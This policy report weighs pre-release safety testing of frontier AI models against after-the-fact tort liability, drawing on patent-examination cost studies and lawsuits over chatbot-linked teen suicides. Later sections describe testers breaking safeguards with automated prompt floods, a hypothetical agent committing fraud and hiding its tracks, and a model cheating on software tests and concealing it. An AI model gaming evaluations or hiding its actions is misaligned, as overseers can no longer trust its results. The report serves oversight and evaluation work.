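# Dividing effort between safety review before an AI model's release and liability after it

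## What review before release and liability after it each do

Pre-release review and post-release liability are two ways of limiting harm from artificial intelligence models. Pre-release review means checking a model for dangers before its developer, the company that trains it, releases it. Post-release liability is the legal duty to pay for harm a model has caused, which injured people enforce through lawsuits. Many dangerous goods are subject to both. For example, a drug company needs a regulator's permission to sell a new medicine, and patients injured by the medicine can often still sue.

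The AI debate centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build them. Review and liability both require money and scarce experts' time, so putting effort into one leaves less for the other, to some extent.

### From training to public use

A developer builds a frontier model by training a network on enormous amounts of text and other data, adjusting the network's numbers, called weights, until it predicts the data well. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Because nobody programs the model's abilities individually, the developer finds out what it can do mostly by trying it. Review of a model therefore consists largely of tests, rather than starting from design drawings as review of a bridge can.

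A developer's staff often use a new model, for instance to write code, before anyone outside the company sees it, and testing overlaps with this period. Testers ask the model to solve hacking problems and help with dangerous biology, and they try to persuade it to comply with requests it has refused. If the results are bad, the developer can retrain the model, add filters, postpone the release or go ahead with it anyway.

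Some developers release a model by selling access to it on their own servers, so they can change or withdraw it later. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. No one can recall those copies, so any danger that testers missed remains in them. In either case, the model keeps changing after release, as developers update it and other firms adjust it or connect it to tools that testers never saw it use.

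A lawsuit requires an injury, and although most injuries happen once the public is using the model, some can happen before release. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine researchers testing an unreleased model by asking it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines, and the company may be liable for its carelessness. Something similar happened in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later sued OpenAI for testing the technology without the necessary protection and monitoring, according to the Lithuanian broadcaster TV3's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singled out one company for a problem that all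 the main laboratories face. A review in the week before release, whoever conducted it, would have come too late to prevent that attack.

### Who reviews a model, and with what power

In the simplest form of review, the developer checks its own model. The developer's staff know the model and have full access to it, but they work for a company that wants to release it, and van der Merwe and colleagues warn that competition can push even careful firms towards weaker precautions.

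A developer may also agree to voluntary outside testing, in which an independent evaluator gets early access to the model and reports what it finds. The developer then decides what to do about the findings. Two government bodies do this testing. The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both were originally named "AI Safety Institute".

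In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and they tried to get round its safeguards against misuse, routinely succeeding. Anthropic released the model, and the institutes had no power to stop it. The case illustrates how a voluntary test gives information to the developer, and later to the public, but leaves the release decision with the developer.

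Under a mandatory audit, the law requires a developer to let an outside examiner check its model or its safety procedures. A regulator can penalise a developer that refuses or fails the audit, but the developer does not need the examiner's consent to release the model. Under an approval system, a developer cannot legally release a model without a regulator's permission. The standard example, which *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) also uses, is the US Food and Drug Administration's control of prescription drugs.

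Whoever decides on a release can wrongly approve a dangerous model or wrongly refuse a safe one. A wrong refusal harms people who would have benefited from the model, and they may never learn of it. With the same tests, a stricter pass mark leads to fewer wrong approvals but more wrong refusals. Better tests can reduce both. Weil, a law professor who favours liability, doubts that regulators can set the pass mark well while experts disagree so deeply about how dangerous the models are. He adds that an approval requirement gives a company little reason to keep investing in safety once it has the permit.

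### The rules of liability

Tort law lets injured people sue those who harmed them. In the United States, it comes mainly from judges and differs from state to state, and it already covers AI developers without any new statute.

The default liability rule is negligence, under which a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Weil uses the example of a driver who runs over a pedestrian to show how narrowly courts tend to examine this. The court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether a lighter car would have been enough. He expects courts to treat AI developers similarly, asking whether a company used well-established safety practices but not whether it should have built such a model at all.

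Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it took reasonable care. Someone who stores explosives in a populated area and blows out the neighbours' windows must pay for the glass, however carefully they stored the explosives. In another of Weil's examples, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent, unknown to the user, sends fraudulent emails, steals identities and covers its tracks. Strict liability spares the victims a step that negligence requires, which is to identify a precaution that the developer neglected and that would have prevented the theft. Perhaps no such precaution existed. Courts have been slow to extend strict liability to new activities, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, and they seldom apply it to makers of dangerous objects who have already sold them.

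Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers legally responsible for harm from defective goods. If a ladder's rung snaps under a person of ordinary weight, the injured climber can sue, and a missing warning can also count as a defect. Van der Merwe and colleagues regard this body of law, which lawyers often call strict, as a mixture of strict rules and rules close to negligence, in proportions that vary by state. They also found in 2024 that courts had mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it came inside a physical one.

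Punitive damages are money a court awards beyond the victim's loss, to punish or deter. If a jury found that the ladder company knew about the weak rungs and sold the ladders anyway, it could award the climber $200,000 for the injuries and another $1 million in punitive damages.

### What damages are for

Ordinary damages compensate the victim, and the prospect of paying them gives companies a reason to prevent the injury. Compensation can be judged case by case, but deterrence depends on what a company, before anything has gone wrong, expects to pay. The useful quantity for deterrence is therefore expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size.

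Take a flaw with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a loss of $500 million:

0.001 × $500,000,000 = $500,000

If a flaw has an expected loss of $500,000, a safeguard that removes it is worth buying for $300,000 but not for $700,000. A developer that would have to pay for the entire loss will buy the $300,000 safeguard out of self-interest, without a regulator requiring it. But if victims could trace only half of the loss to the model, the developer would expect to pay only $250,000 and would not buy the safeguard, even though everyone else would still benefit from it. Tracing losses is difficult. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that someone whose bank password is stolen may never discover that an AI system was involved.

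A one-in-a-million chance of a $500 billion loss also has an expected harm of $500,000. But hardly any company could pay that much, and a developer has no financial reason to guard against the part of a loss that it could never pay. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it owes. This report uses "uncompensable harm" for worse cases, in which the harm exceeds what anyone can pay, cannot be undone, or leaves nobody to sue or be paid. Damages also depend on the injury that occurred, so a company may pay very little for a near miss, an event that did limited harm but could have been a catastrophe.

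### Two lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

The best-known attempts to make AI companies pay concern chatbots and suicide. Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of talking to simulated characters on the app Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She alleged that the company had not built in proper safety measures and that the app had not responded adequately when her son wrote about harming himself. She later told Congress that she was the first person in the United States to bring such a suit against an AI company, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*.

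The company argued that the First Amendment covers a chatbot's output. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on that ground, according to Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit*, and in May 2025 the claims of defective design and failure to warn went forward. Legal commentators disagree about how much she decided. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says it is still an open question whether a chatbot is a "product", while National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) interprets her ruling as treating it as one. A trial might have resolved this, but in January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with the families in four other cases. The terms were not available when Duffy (2026) reported the agreement in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health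 harms*. By then, almost two years after the death, no court had ruled on whether the company was at fault.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 and planned a court-supervised sale by the end of the year. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023, but it now listed assets of between $50 million and $100 million, according to dpa-AFX's *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026). In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), the company spoke of "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". A family bringing a new claim would be suing a company that might soon not exist.

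*Raine v. OpenAI* is still pending. Matt and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death of their sixteen-year-old son, Adam. Their claims include wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They say that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, encouraged him to take his own life and that the company failed to warn parents of known dangers. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports both the company's defence and the family's reply. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It blames Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, points to terms of service that forbid users to seek advice on self-harm, and says he had reported having suicidal thoughts years before he used it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that Adam had used ChatGPT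 in "the very way it was programmed to act". This disagreement matters to the case because courts usually excuse a defendant from injuries that it could not have foreseen.

In February 2026 a judge joined *Raine* to other ChatGPT cases for shared pretrial work (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). The group contains twelve cases, according to National Law Review. Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Four more private suits followed in October, and their lawyers expect them to join the group. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, also report separate suits that eight state attorneys general filed on the same day. The states allege, among other things, that OpenAI hurried from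 release to release with too little safety testing, so the adequacy of its review is now being litigated. As of 1 December 2026, the families suing in San Francisco still did not know whether the law could hold the company responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026).

The suits have probably changed behaviour already. Both companies added protections for young users, and Character.AI stopped open-ended conversations for anyone under eighteen, although the companies were also under pressure from the press and politicians. A short test before release probably would not have caught a danger that grew over months of private conversation. Review is better suited than liability to a model that can help someone build a weapon, because testers can look for that ability in advance and a lawsuit afterwards may be worth little.

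### Where more effort would count

Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one instrument, with liability filling the gaps, while Weil would make liability the main instrument because it can work without prior agreement on how large the risks are. Both instruments already exist, so a government or developer with a little more to spend only has to decide whether to put it into, say, another month of testing or into rules and courts that make what a developer pays match the harm more closely. The total good that testing or liability does is a poor guide to that decision, because early tests may catch the obvious dangers and leave little for later ones to find, and developers may learn nothing from a further lawsuit that they did not learn from the last one. The decision depends on where the next dollar or hour of effort would prevent more loss, a kind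 of comparison lawyers have made before for patents.

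## The cost comparison worked out for patents

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from using an invention for a number of years. In the United States, inventors apply to the Patent and Trademark Office, where an examiner checks whether the invention is new and not obvious given earlier inventions and publications (prior art). Examiners sometimes grant patents they should have refused. If the owner of one of these patents sues a competitor for using the invention, the competitor can argue that the patent is invalid, and the court will invalidate it if it agrees. Every patent is therefore reviewed before approval, but only a few are reviewed again, much more closely, in a later dispute.

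By 2000 many critics wanted the patent office to examine applications more carefully, especially those for software and ways of doing business on the Internet. Lemley (2001), in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, agreed that the office let bad patents through. But most patents, good or bad, have no effect on anyone, so he concluded that it was cheaper to leave close scrutiny to the courts. Economists call it rational ignorance when people choose not to learn something because the information would cost more than it is worth.

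### Lemley's calculation

Lemley started from about 275,000 applications a year, of which some 150,000 ended in a patent. An examiner spent an average of eighteen hours on each application, including reading it, searching the prior art, writing objections and dealing with the applicant's replies. Lemley estimated that lawyers and fees cost $20,000 for a new application and $5,000 for a refiled one. Altogether, applicants were spending $4.33 billion a year.

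He then estimated how many patents are litigated and how many lapse. Owners filed about 1,600 lawsuits a year, over at most 2,000 different patents, and only about a hundred cases reached trial. On these figures, no more than 2% of patents ever lead to a lawsuit. Nearly two-thirds lapse early because their owners stop paying the fees that keep them in force.

The few lawsuits are expensive, with a median cost to each side of $799,000 through the end of discovery, when the parties exchange evidence, and about $1.5 million through trial and appeal. Allowing for cases that settle early, Lemley estimated that lawsuits cost $2.1 billion a year. Other patent owners collect royalties without suing anyone. Nobody knew how many patents were licensed this way, but Lemley guessed 5,250 a year, at a cost of $100,000 each in negotiation and legal advice. That brought the yearly total for lawsuits and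 licensing to $2.62 billion.

Lemley assumed that doubling an examiner's time on each application to thirty-six hours would raise the cost of an application by only half, because the applicant's lawyers would have more objections to answer but would still draft the application only once. He also assumed that applications and granted patents would each fall by a tenth. He thought this generous to the reformers, since by one count the office was eventually granting 97% of the applications it received. Applicants would then spend $5.85 billion a year, $1.52 billion more than before. If a tenth fewer patents meant a tenth fewer disputes, that would save only $262 million.

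Lemley calculated that society could spend a similar sum on more than a thousand extra hours of searching, expert analysis and hearings for each patent that owners take to court.

### When more review pays for itself

His reasoning gives a general rule. More review pays for itself when

extra review cost per item < share of items that end in disputes × fraction of those disputes that the extra review prevents × cost of each dispute

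For patents, the extra $1.52 billion comes to about $10,100 for each of the 150,000 patents granted. About 5% of patents end in a lawsuit or a paid licence, at an average cost of roughly $350,000, and Lemley expected longer examination to prevent a tenth of these disputes:

0.05 × 0.10 × $350,000 = $1,750

The extra examination would thus cost nearly six times what it saved.

The tenth was a guess, so Lemley tried a much higher number. In cases that ended with a final ruling on validity, courts had struck down 46% of the patents. If eighteen more hours allowed examiners to catch every one of these, and the same proportion of bad patents among those licensed, the saving would rise to $1.21 billion, which is still less than $1.52 billion. The break-even point follows from his totals:

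$1.52 billion ÷ $2.62 billion = 0.58

Longer examination would have to prevent about 58% of all disputes to pay for itself. Rejecting every bad patent would prevent only 46%, so longer examination would also have to prevent disputes over good patents. Lemley considered barring all challenges to granted patents, which would save the parties another $625 million and might make the reform worthwhile. But an examiner who had heard only from the applicant would then have the final say after thirty-six hours, on a question that courts and lawyers now spend hundreds or thousands of hours on.

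The rule counts only the cost of disputes. Any damage that bad patents do without causing a dispute also belongs on the right-hand side and makes review more attractive. If stricter examiners reject more good inventions, that loss belongs on the left.

### Harm that never reaches a court

A bad patent can do damage without a lawsuit. A small company may drop a product after receiving a letter about a patent, even if a court would have thrown the patent out. Lemley thought this uncommon, because most businesses do not search for patents they haven't been told about, and some avoid reading patents so that no one can accuse them of knowingly infringing. He had no data on how many products companies had dropped.

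He did put a price on holdups, in which the owner of a bad patent demands a royalty low enough that paying is cheaper than going to court. He allowed for 338 holdups a year among the patents that longer examination would stop. In each, two companies would pay up to $656,000 apiece, his average for the cost of a lawsuit, which makes at most $443 million. Adding the $262 million saved on disputes brings the total to $705 million, less than half the cost of the extra examination.

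Lemley tested the 46% figure and the holdups separately, but combining them reverses his answer. If longer examination stopped 46% of the patents that end in disputes, his method would put the savings at about $2 billion in holdup payments, in addition to the $1.21 billion in legal costs. Including holdups lowers the break-even share from 58% to about 22%. This is the most favourable case for review, since Lemley meant his holdup figure as an upper limit and a royalty mostly moves money from one company to another. Still, the result depends heavily on how much harm a bad patent does while nobody is contesting it.

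Leaving validity to the courts also causes delay. For patents that went to a final ruling, courts decided validity an average of 8.6 years after the grant, and many decisions took thirteen or fourteen years. Competitors spend those years not knowing whether they may use the invention. Lemley accepted the point but replied that longer examination would delay all 275,000 applications, while preventing long uncertainty over at most a couple of hundred patents a year. He did not try to compare the two delays.

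### What happened when examiners had less time

To find out how many bad patents an extra hour of review would catch, a researcher would ideally give some examiners more time than others and compare their decisions. The patent office's promotion rules come close to this, because the office expects examiners to work faster as they rise through the federal pay grades. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner at grade 7 has 45.1 hours per application and one at grade 14 has 23.4.

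Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, used this pattern to redo Lemley's comparison and came to the opposite conclusion. They followed the same examiners through their careers, with data on 3.9 million applications from 2001 to 2017. Wasserman (2019), in *Promoting the Useful Arts*, her testimony to a Senate subcommittee, described the main finding of their earlier work. When examiners reached grade 14, they granted patents at a rate 13% to 29% higher than at grade 7. They also searched less for prior art and made fewer time-consuming objections.

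The rise probably isn't due to senior examiners getting better applications, because the office assigns applications within a technical group more or less at random. Nor does experience seem to make examiners more lenient. Among those who stayed at the same grade, grant rates tended to fall over the years and then jump at the next promotion. The extra patents might still have been good ones that junior examiners wrongly refused. To check this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. The inventions that American examiners patented after promotion did worse there. Foreign decisions are an imperfect test, as Wasserman acknowledged, but she also cited a later study that found no sign that examiners with more time refuse more valid patents.

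The patents granted in a hurry also caused more disputes. Applications handled by examiners at the fourteenth grade led to 1.78 times as many assertions in lawsuits as those handled at the seventh, according to Frakes and Wasserman. They estimated that doubling examination time would reduce the office's grant rate by 27% and the number of patents in lawsuits by 44%, while Lemley had assumed 10% for both. Doubling is within the range of the data, because it would give examiners at the fourteenth grade, who complete about 59% of all reviews, roughly the hours they had at the seventh.

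Wasserman told the Senate that doubling examiners' time would cost the office $660 million a year in staff. It would save $491 million in federal lawsuits and $112 million before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the office that hears challenges to granted patents. Applicants would save $301 million, because examiners with more time would settle an application in fewer rounds of objection and reply. The savings total $904 million.

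Without the $301 million, the savings would be $603 million and would not cover the cost. A reviewer of the article on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, pointed out this weakness and questioned whether longer examination leads to fewer rounds and whether the office could hire that many more examiners of similar quality. The savings on lawsuits are also uncertain, ranging from $332 million to $882 million before discounting, depending on how far the average lawsuit was assumed to get before it ended. Because these savings arrive years after the examination, Frakes and Wasserman discounted them at 3% a year in the main estimate and 7% in an alternative. With the lowest figure and the 7% rate, total savings would be about $634 million, just under the cost.

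The $904 million, however, leaves out most of the harm that bad patents do outside disputes, including higher prices, blocked research and holdup royalties. Adding even a modest amount for these harms would cover the shortfall in the pessimistic case. The argument for at least some extra examination therefore looks stronger than the argument against it, though doubling it immediately would be risky because the estimates are drawn from examiner promotions. Jotwell's reviewer suggested increasing examination hours gradually and testing the effect.

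More hours would not fix every weakness in the office's review. Wasserman told the Senate that the office spent about $4,200 examining an average application in 2016 but charged large companies only $1,600 for it. It made up the difference from fees that owners pay after they get a patent. She and Frakes studied data on 4.7 million applications and found that when the office was short of money, it became more generous towards the applicants whose patents would bring in the most fees.

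### Why the two estimates differ

The disagreement has two sources, the number of disputes that longer examination prevents and the price of the examination.

| If examiners had twice the time | Lemley | Frakes and Wasserman |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in patents granted | 10% (assumed) | 27% (estimated) |
| Fall in litigation costs | 10% (assumed) | 44% (estimated) |
| Extra cost per year | $1.52 billion | $660 million |
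| Savings per year | $262 million | $904 million |

Changing only the cost of longer examination, or only the share of disputes it prevents, does not change Lemley's conclusion that it would cost more than it saves. If longer examination prevented 44% of the $2.62 billion in his calculation, it would save about $1.15 billion, still less than the $1.52 billion he expected it to cost. If it cost only $660 million but prevented a tenth of disputes, it would also lose money. The comparison is rough because the two studies use prices and application numbers from different periods.

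Most of the gap in cost comes from applicants' legal fees. Lemley expected tougher examiners to create more work for the lawyers, whereas Frakes and Wasserman found little sign of higher fees per round and good evidence of fewer rounds. They therefore expect a careful review to make the rest of the approval process cheaper, a saving Lemley did not include in his calculation.

Neither study supports relying on examination alone or litigation alone. Lemley declined to endorse registering patents without examining them, and Frakes and Wasserman's proposal would still let people challenge patents in court. They disagree about whether a few more hours of examination per application would be worth the cost.

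### Who challenges a bad patent

Leaving mistakes to the courts works only if someone challenges them there. A company that gets a patent struck down pays for the whole case, while every competitor also gains the right to use the invention. If the owner of a bad patent asks twenty companies for $100,000 each, each company does better by paying, because defending a lawsuit through trial costs about $1.5 million. Together they pay $2 million, which is more than one of them would have spent to defeat the patent for all twenty.

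Lemley wanted to encourage such challenges by letting courts order owners of clearly invalid patents to pay the challenger's legal costs in more cases. This would help a company confident of winning, but the company would still have to fund the case and risk losing.

Lemley was also concerned about how courts treated the patents that reached them. American courts presumed that a granted patent was valid and demanded "clear and convincing" evidence to the contrary, even when the challenger produced prior art that the examiner had never seen. Jurors tended to believe that examiners had spent far longer on a patent than they had. Lemley saw that this undermined his own argument, because if the office examines quickly on the expectation that courts will look closely later, and the courts then defer to the office, nobody looks closely. He wanted challengers to have to show only that a patent was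 more likely than not invalid.

Some patent systems examine important patents more closely without waiting for a lawsuit. European law lets competitors oppose a patent at the patent office, and between 1994 and 1997 they did so for about 6.5% of patents. Lemley thought this could be a good use of money if the patents that competitors oppose are the ones that would otherwise end up in court. He also liked a system modelled on Japan's, in which an inventor can register an invention cheaply but must have it examined before enforcing the patent. Inventors would then identify the valuable patents themselves by choosing which to have examined, and examiners could spend more time on each one.

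### Five premises behind light review

Lemley's case for light review followed by disputes depends on five premises. He argued for some of them and could take the others for granted because of patent law. He wrote only about patents, so applying the premises to AI models extends his argument. A company that releases a few models a year is also in a very different position from a patent office with 275,000 applications.

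1. Few of many items matter. About 5% of patents lead to a lawsuit or a paid licence, so most of the money spent on examining all of them more closely would go on patents that nobody will ever use against anyone. The premise weakens if there are few items to review, or if reviewers can tell beforehand which ones will matter and concentrate on those.

2. The later inquiry is the better one for its price. In a patent lawsuit, a competitor with a great deal to lose searches for prior art that an examiner could not have found in eighteen hours. The parties spend far more on that patent than the office did, but they do so for very few patents. The advantage shrinks if courts defer to the first review, or if the facts are harder to establish later than they were before approval.

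3. A wrong approval does little harm before it is disputed. An unused patent harms hardly anyone, however bad it is. Holdup royalties and abandoned products are exceptions, and counting the royalties at Lemley's upper limit was enough to lower the break-even share from 58% to about 22%.

4. Someone will sue, and the loser can pay. In patent law the owner usually starts the dispute, and the accused competitor has a reason to attack the patent in its defence, though it may prefer to pay a small royalty. Ability to pay matters less here, because a court can strike down a bankrupt company's patent as easily as a rich one's. It matters more under post-release liability, where the remedy is money and the loser may be judgment-proof.

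5. The remedy undoes the error. Once a court strikes down a patent, everyone may use the invention. A company that stayed out of the market for eight years does not get those years back, so the remedy is incomplete even for patents, but the harm stops and is mostly a loss of money.

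## What reviewing an AI model costs and what it catches

Lemley argued against longer patent examination partly because few patents ever matter. By contrast, very little money goes to testing frontier models that nobody uses, because the leading developers together release perhaps a few dozen models a year, and a successful one can have millions of users within weeks.

The patent logic may still hold for small models. Companies and hobbyists often fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further on their own data, and most of the resulting models have few users. Examining 10,000 of them at $3 million each would cost $30 billion. Checking most of them lightly and waiting for complaints would be far cheaper, if a regulator could tell which ones need only a light check. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that fine-tuning a model or building software around it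 can change how dangerous it is, which makes it hard to say when a modified model counts as a new one.

### The price of testing

Representative Jay Obernolte, who has sponsored a bill to write the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. An earlier draft bill of his would have provided the same amount, $300 million over three years, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported. If the centre spent all of it on testing thirty models a year, each would get:

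$100 million ÷ 30 ≈ $3.3 million

The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, which is about $333,000 for each of thirty models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's funds nearer $15 million, counting half of a two-year loan. The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than a hundred technical staff. That would come to £2.2 million per model, but that budget also covers research and grants. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

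Finding people to review AI models may be harder than finding the money. Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science and technology official, told Congress that the experts who could do this testing would easily earn more in the private sector. For comparison, Carpenter and Ezell note that US government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

Running the tests can be cheap. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the AI Security Institute worked with the security company Irregular to test how well models did on hacking tasks when they could work for longer. Each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. An attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so a hundred tasks with ten attempts each would cost around $10,000.

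Longer tasks cost much more. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* estimates that a task that would take a person a week can require billions of tokens. At $60 for 50 million tokens, one attempt using a billion tokens would cost $1,200. A thousand such attempts would cost $1.2 million, more than a third of the $3.3 million.

Developers also spend heavily on tests. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards that work for many different requests. If an hour cost $1.50, this one kind of test would have cost about $1 million.

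### What it costs to wait

Outside testers usually get little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most model evaluations, but the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release. Access seldom begins more than a few weeks before a launch, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also notes. With three weeks or less, testers can try basic prompts and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests, build the software a model needs for a hard task, or repeat a test that went wrong.

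More time could mean a later release, which may cost the developer far more than the tests. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). That is about $1.25 billion a week. Suppose a new model would raise sales by a tenth, and testers hold it back for four weeks:

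0.10 × $1.25 billion × 4 = $500 million

The developer would lose about 150 times the test's $3.3 million price. It would have reason to resist even a free test that delayed the release.

The rest of society would lose much less than $500 million. Many customers would keep using the old model or buy a competitor's, so part of the developer's loss would be another company's gain. Some of the revenue would have paid for chips and electricity that can be used for other work in the meantime. Society loses the extra benefit the new model would have brought over what people use instead. That benefit can be larger than sales figures suggest, because a hospital or research group may get much more out of a model than it pays. Nobody has measured the loss well, and revenue is a poor estimate of it.

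Some testing causes no delay because outsiders can do it while the developer is still preparing the release. A developer can also release a model in stages, so that some people benefit from it while others wait. At the US government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, and it kept testing the model during this preview. The publication Transformer describes this as the administration delaying and then approving the model, although no statute required OpenAI to get permission.

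### Detection rates and the two errors

A review's detection rate is the share of dangerous models that it identifies as dangerous. If everyone acts on the results, the dangerous models it misses are wrongly approved. The review's rate of wrong refusals is the share of safe models that it holds back. Suppose that three of thirty models are dangerous, and reviewers catch two of them but also hold back three of the twenty-seven safe ones. Their detection rate is 67% and their rate of wrong refusals is only 11%, but three of the five models they hold back are safe. When most models are safe, even a fairly accurate review will hold back many that it should have approved.

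The more a test costs, the more flaws it must catch to be worth running, as in the break-even rule for patents. If one model in fifty has a flaw that would cause $5 billion of harm, the expected harm per model is $100 million. A $3.3 million test that causes no delay breaks even if it catches 3.3% of such flaws and the developer fixes them. If the test also delays the release by four weeks, at a loss to society of $10 million a week, it must catch about 43%. Cheap tests that run alongside the developer's own work are therefore worth having even if they miss most flaws, but a test that causes a long delay must catch far more of them.

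Nobody knows what share of the dangers in frontier models testers catch. Frakes and Wasserman could compare American patent decisions with those of examiners abroad, but AI testers have no complete list of the dangers in released models to compare their findings with, and some dangers they missed may not have surfaced yet. The available evidence covers what testers have found and how their tests go wrong.

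### What outside testers find

Testers are very good at finding holes in safeguards. By May 2026 the AI Security Institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. A reporter watched the institute's staff ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. They also got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours. The companies then try to fix the gaps the institute has found.

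Safeguards have become harder to break. Between two generations of models, the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, about a 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But if every model can still be jailbroken, a regulator that refused any model that could be would refuse them all, including those whose remaining weaknesses matter little. A workable pass mark would have to use something like the time and skill needed to break the safeguards, and somebody would have to decide how much is enough.

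How much testers find also depends on who they are and what they receive. Transformer compared OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 with Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable. Both companies listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by its American counterpart. The American centre may have found some that it could not publish, since the administration stopped it from releasing its assessments in June 2026. CAISI, as the centre was then called, said in a press release that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence but had no permanent head, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026).

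The British institute depends on goodwill for access to models, and it cannot find problems in a model it never receives. In September 2026 it said that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until the United States had finished its own review. By October the institute was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

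### Tests that give the wrong reading

Some tests miss what a model can do because they stop too early. The AI Security Institute estimates models' time horizons in hacking. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the newest models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the institute allowed 50 million tokens per attempt instead of 2.5 million. In one simulated network, which would take an expert about 20 hours to break into, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester on a small budget would have recorded a failure and might have called the model safe. This error is fairly cheap to correct, at least for hacking and programming. On a set of health questions, extra tokens made no difference.

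Other tests have become too easy. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the institute's hacking suite, even with the small allowance. If the best models all score close to 100%, the suite can't show how much more dangerous one is than another, or how well any of them would do on a harder task. The institute then has to build harder tests, and a few weeks of access before a release is too short for that.

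Cheating makes results even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. It cheated at a higher rate than any other publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considered none of the figures reliable. The cheating was still a useful discovery about the model. OpenAI gave METR good access, including the model's reasoning and a version without the usual guardrails, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication.

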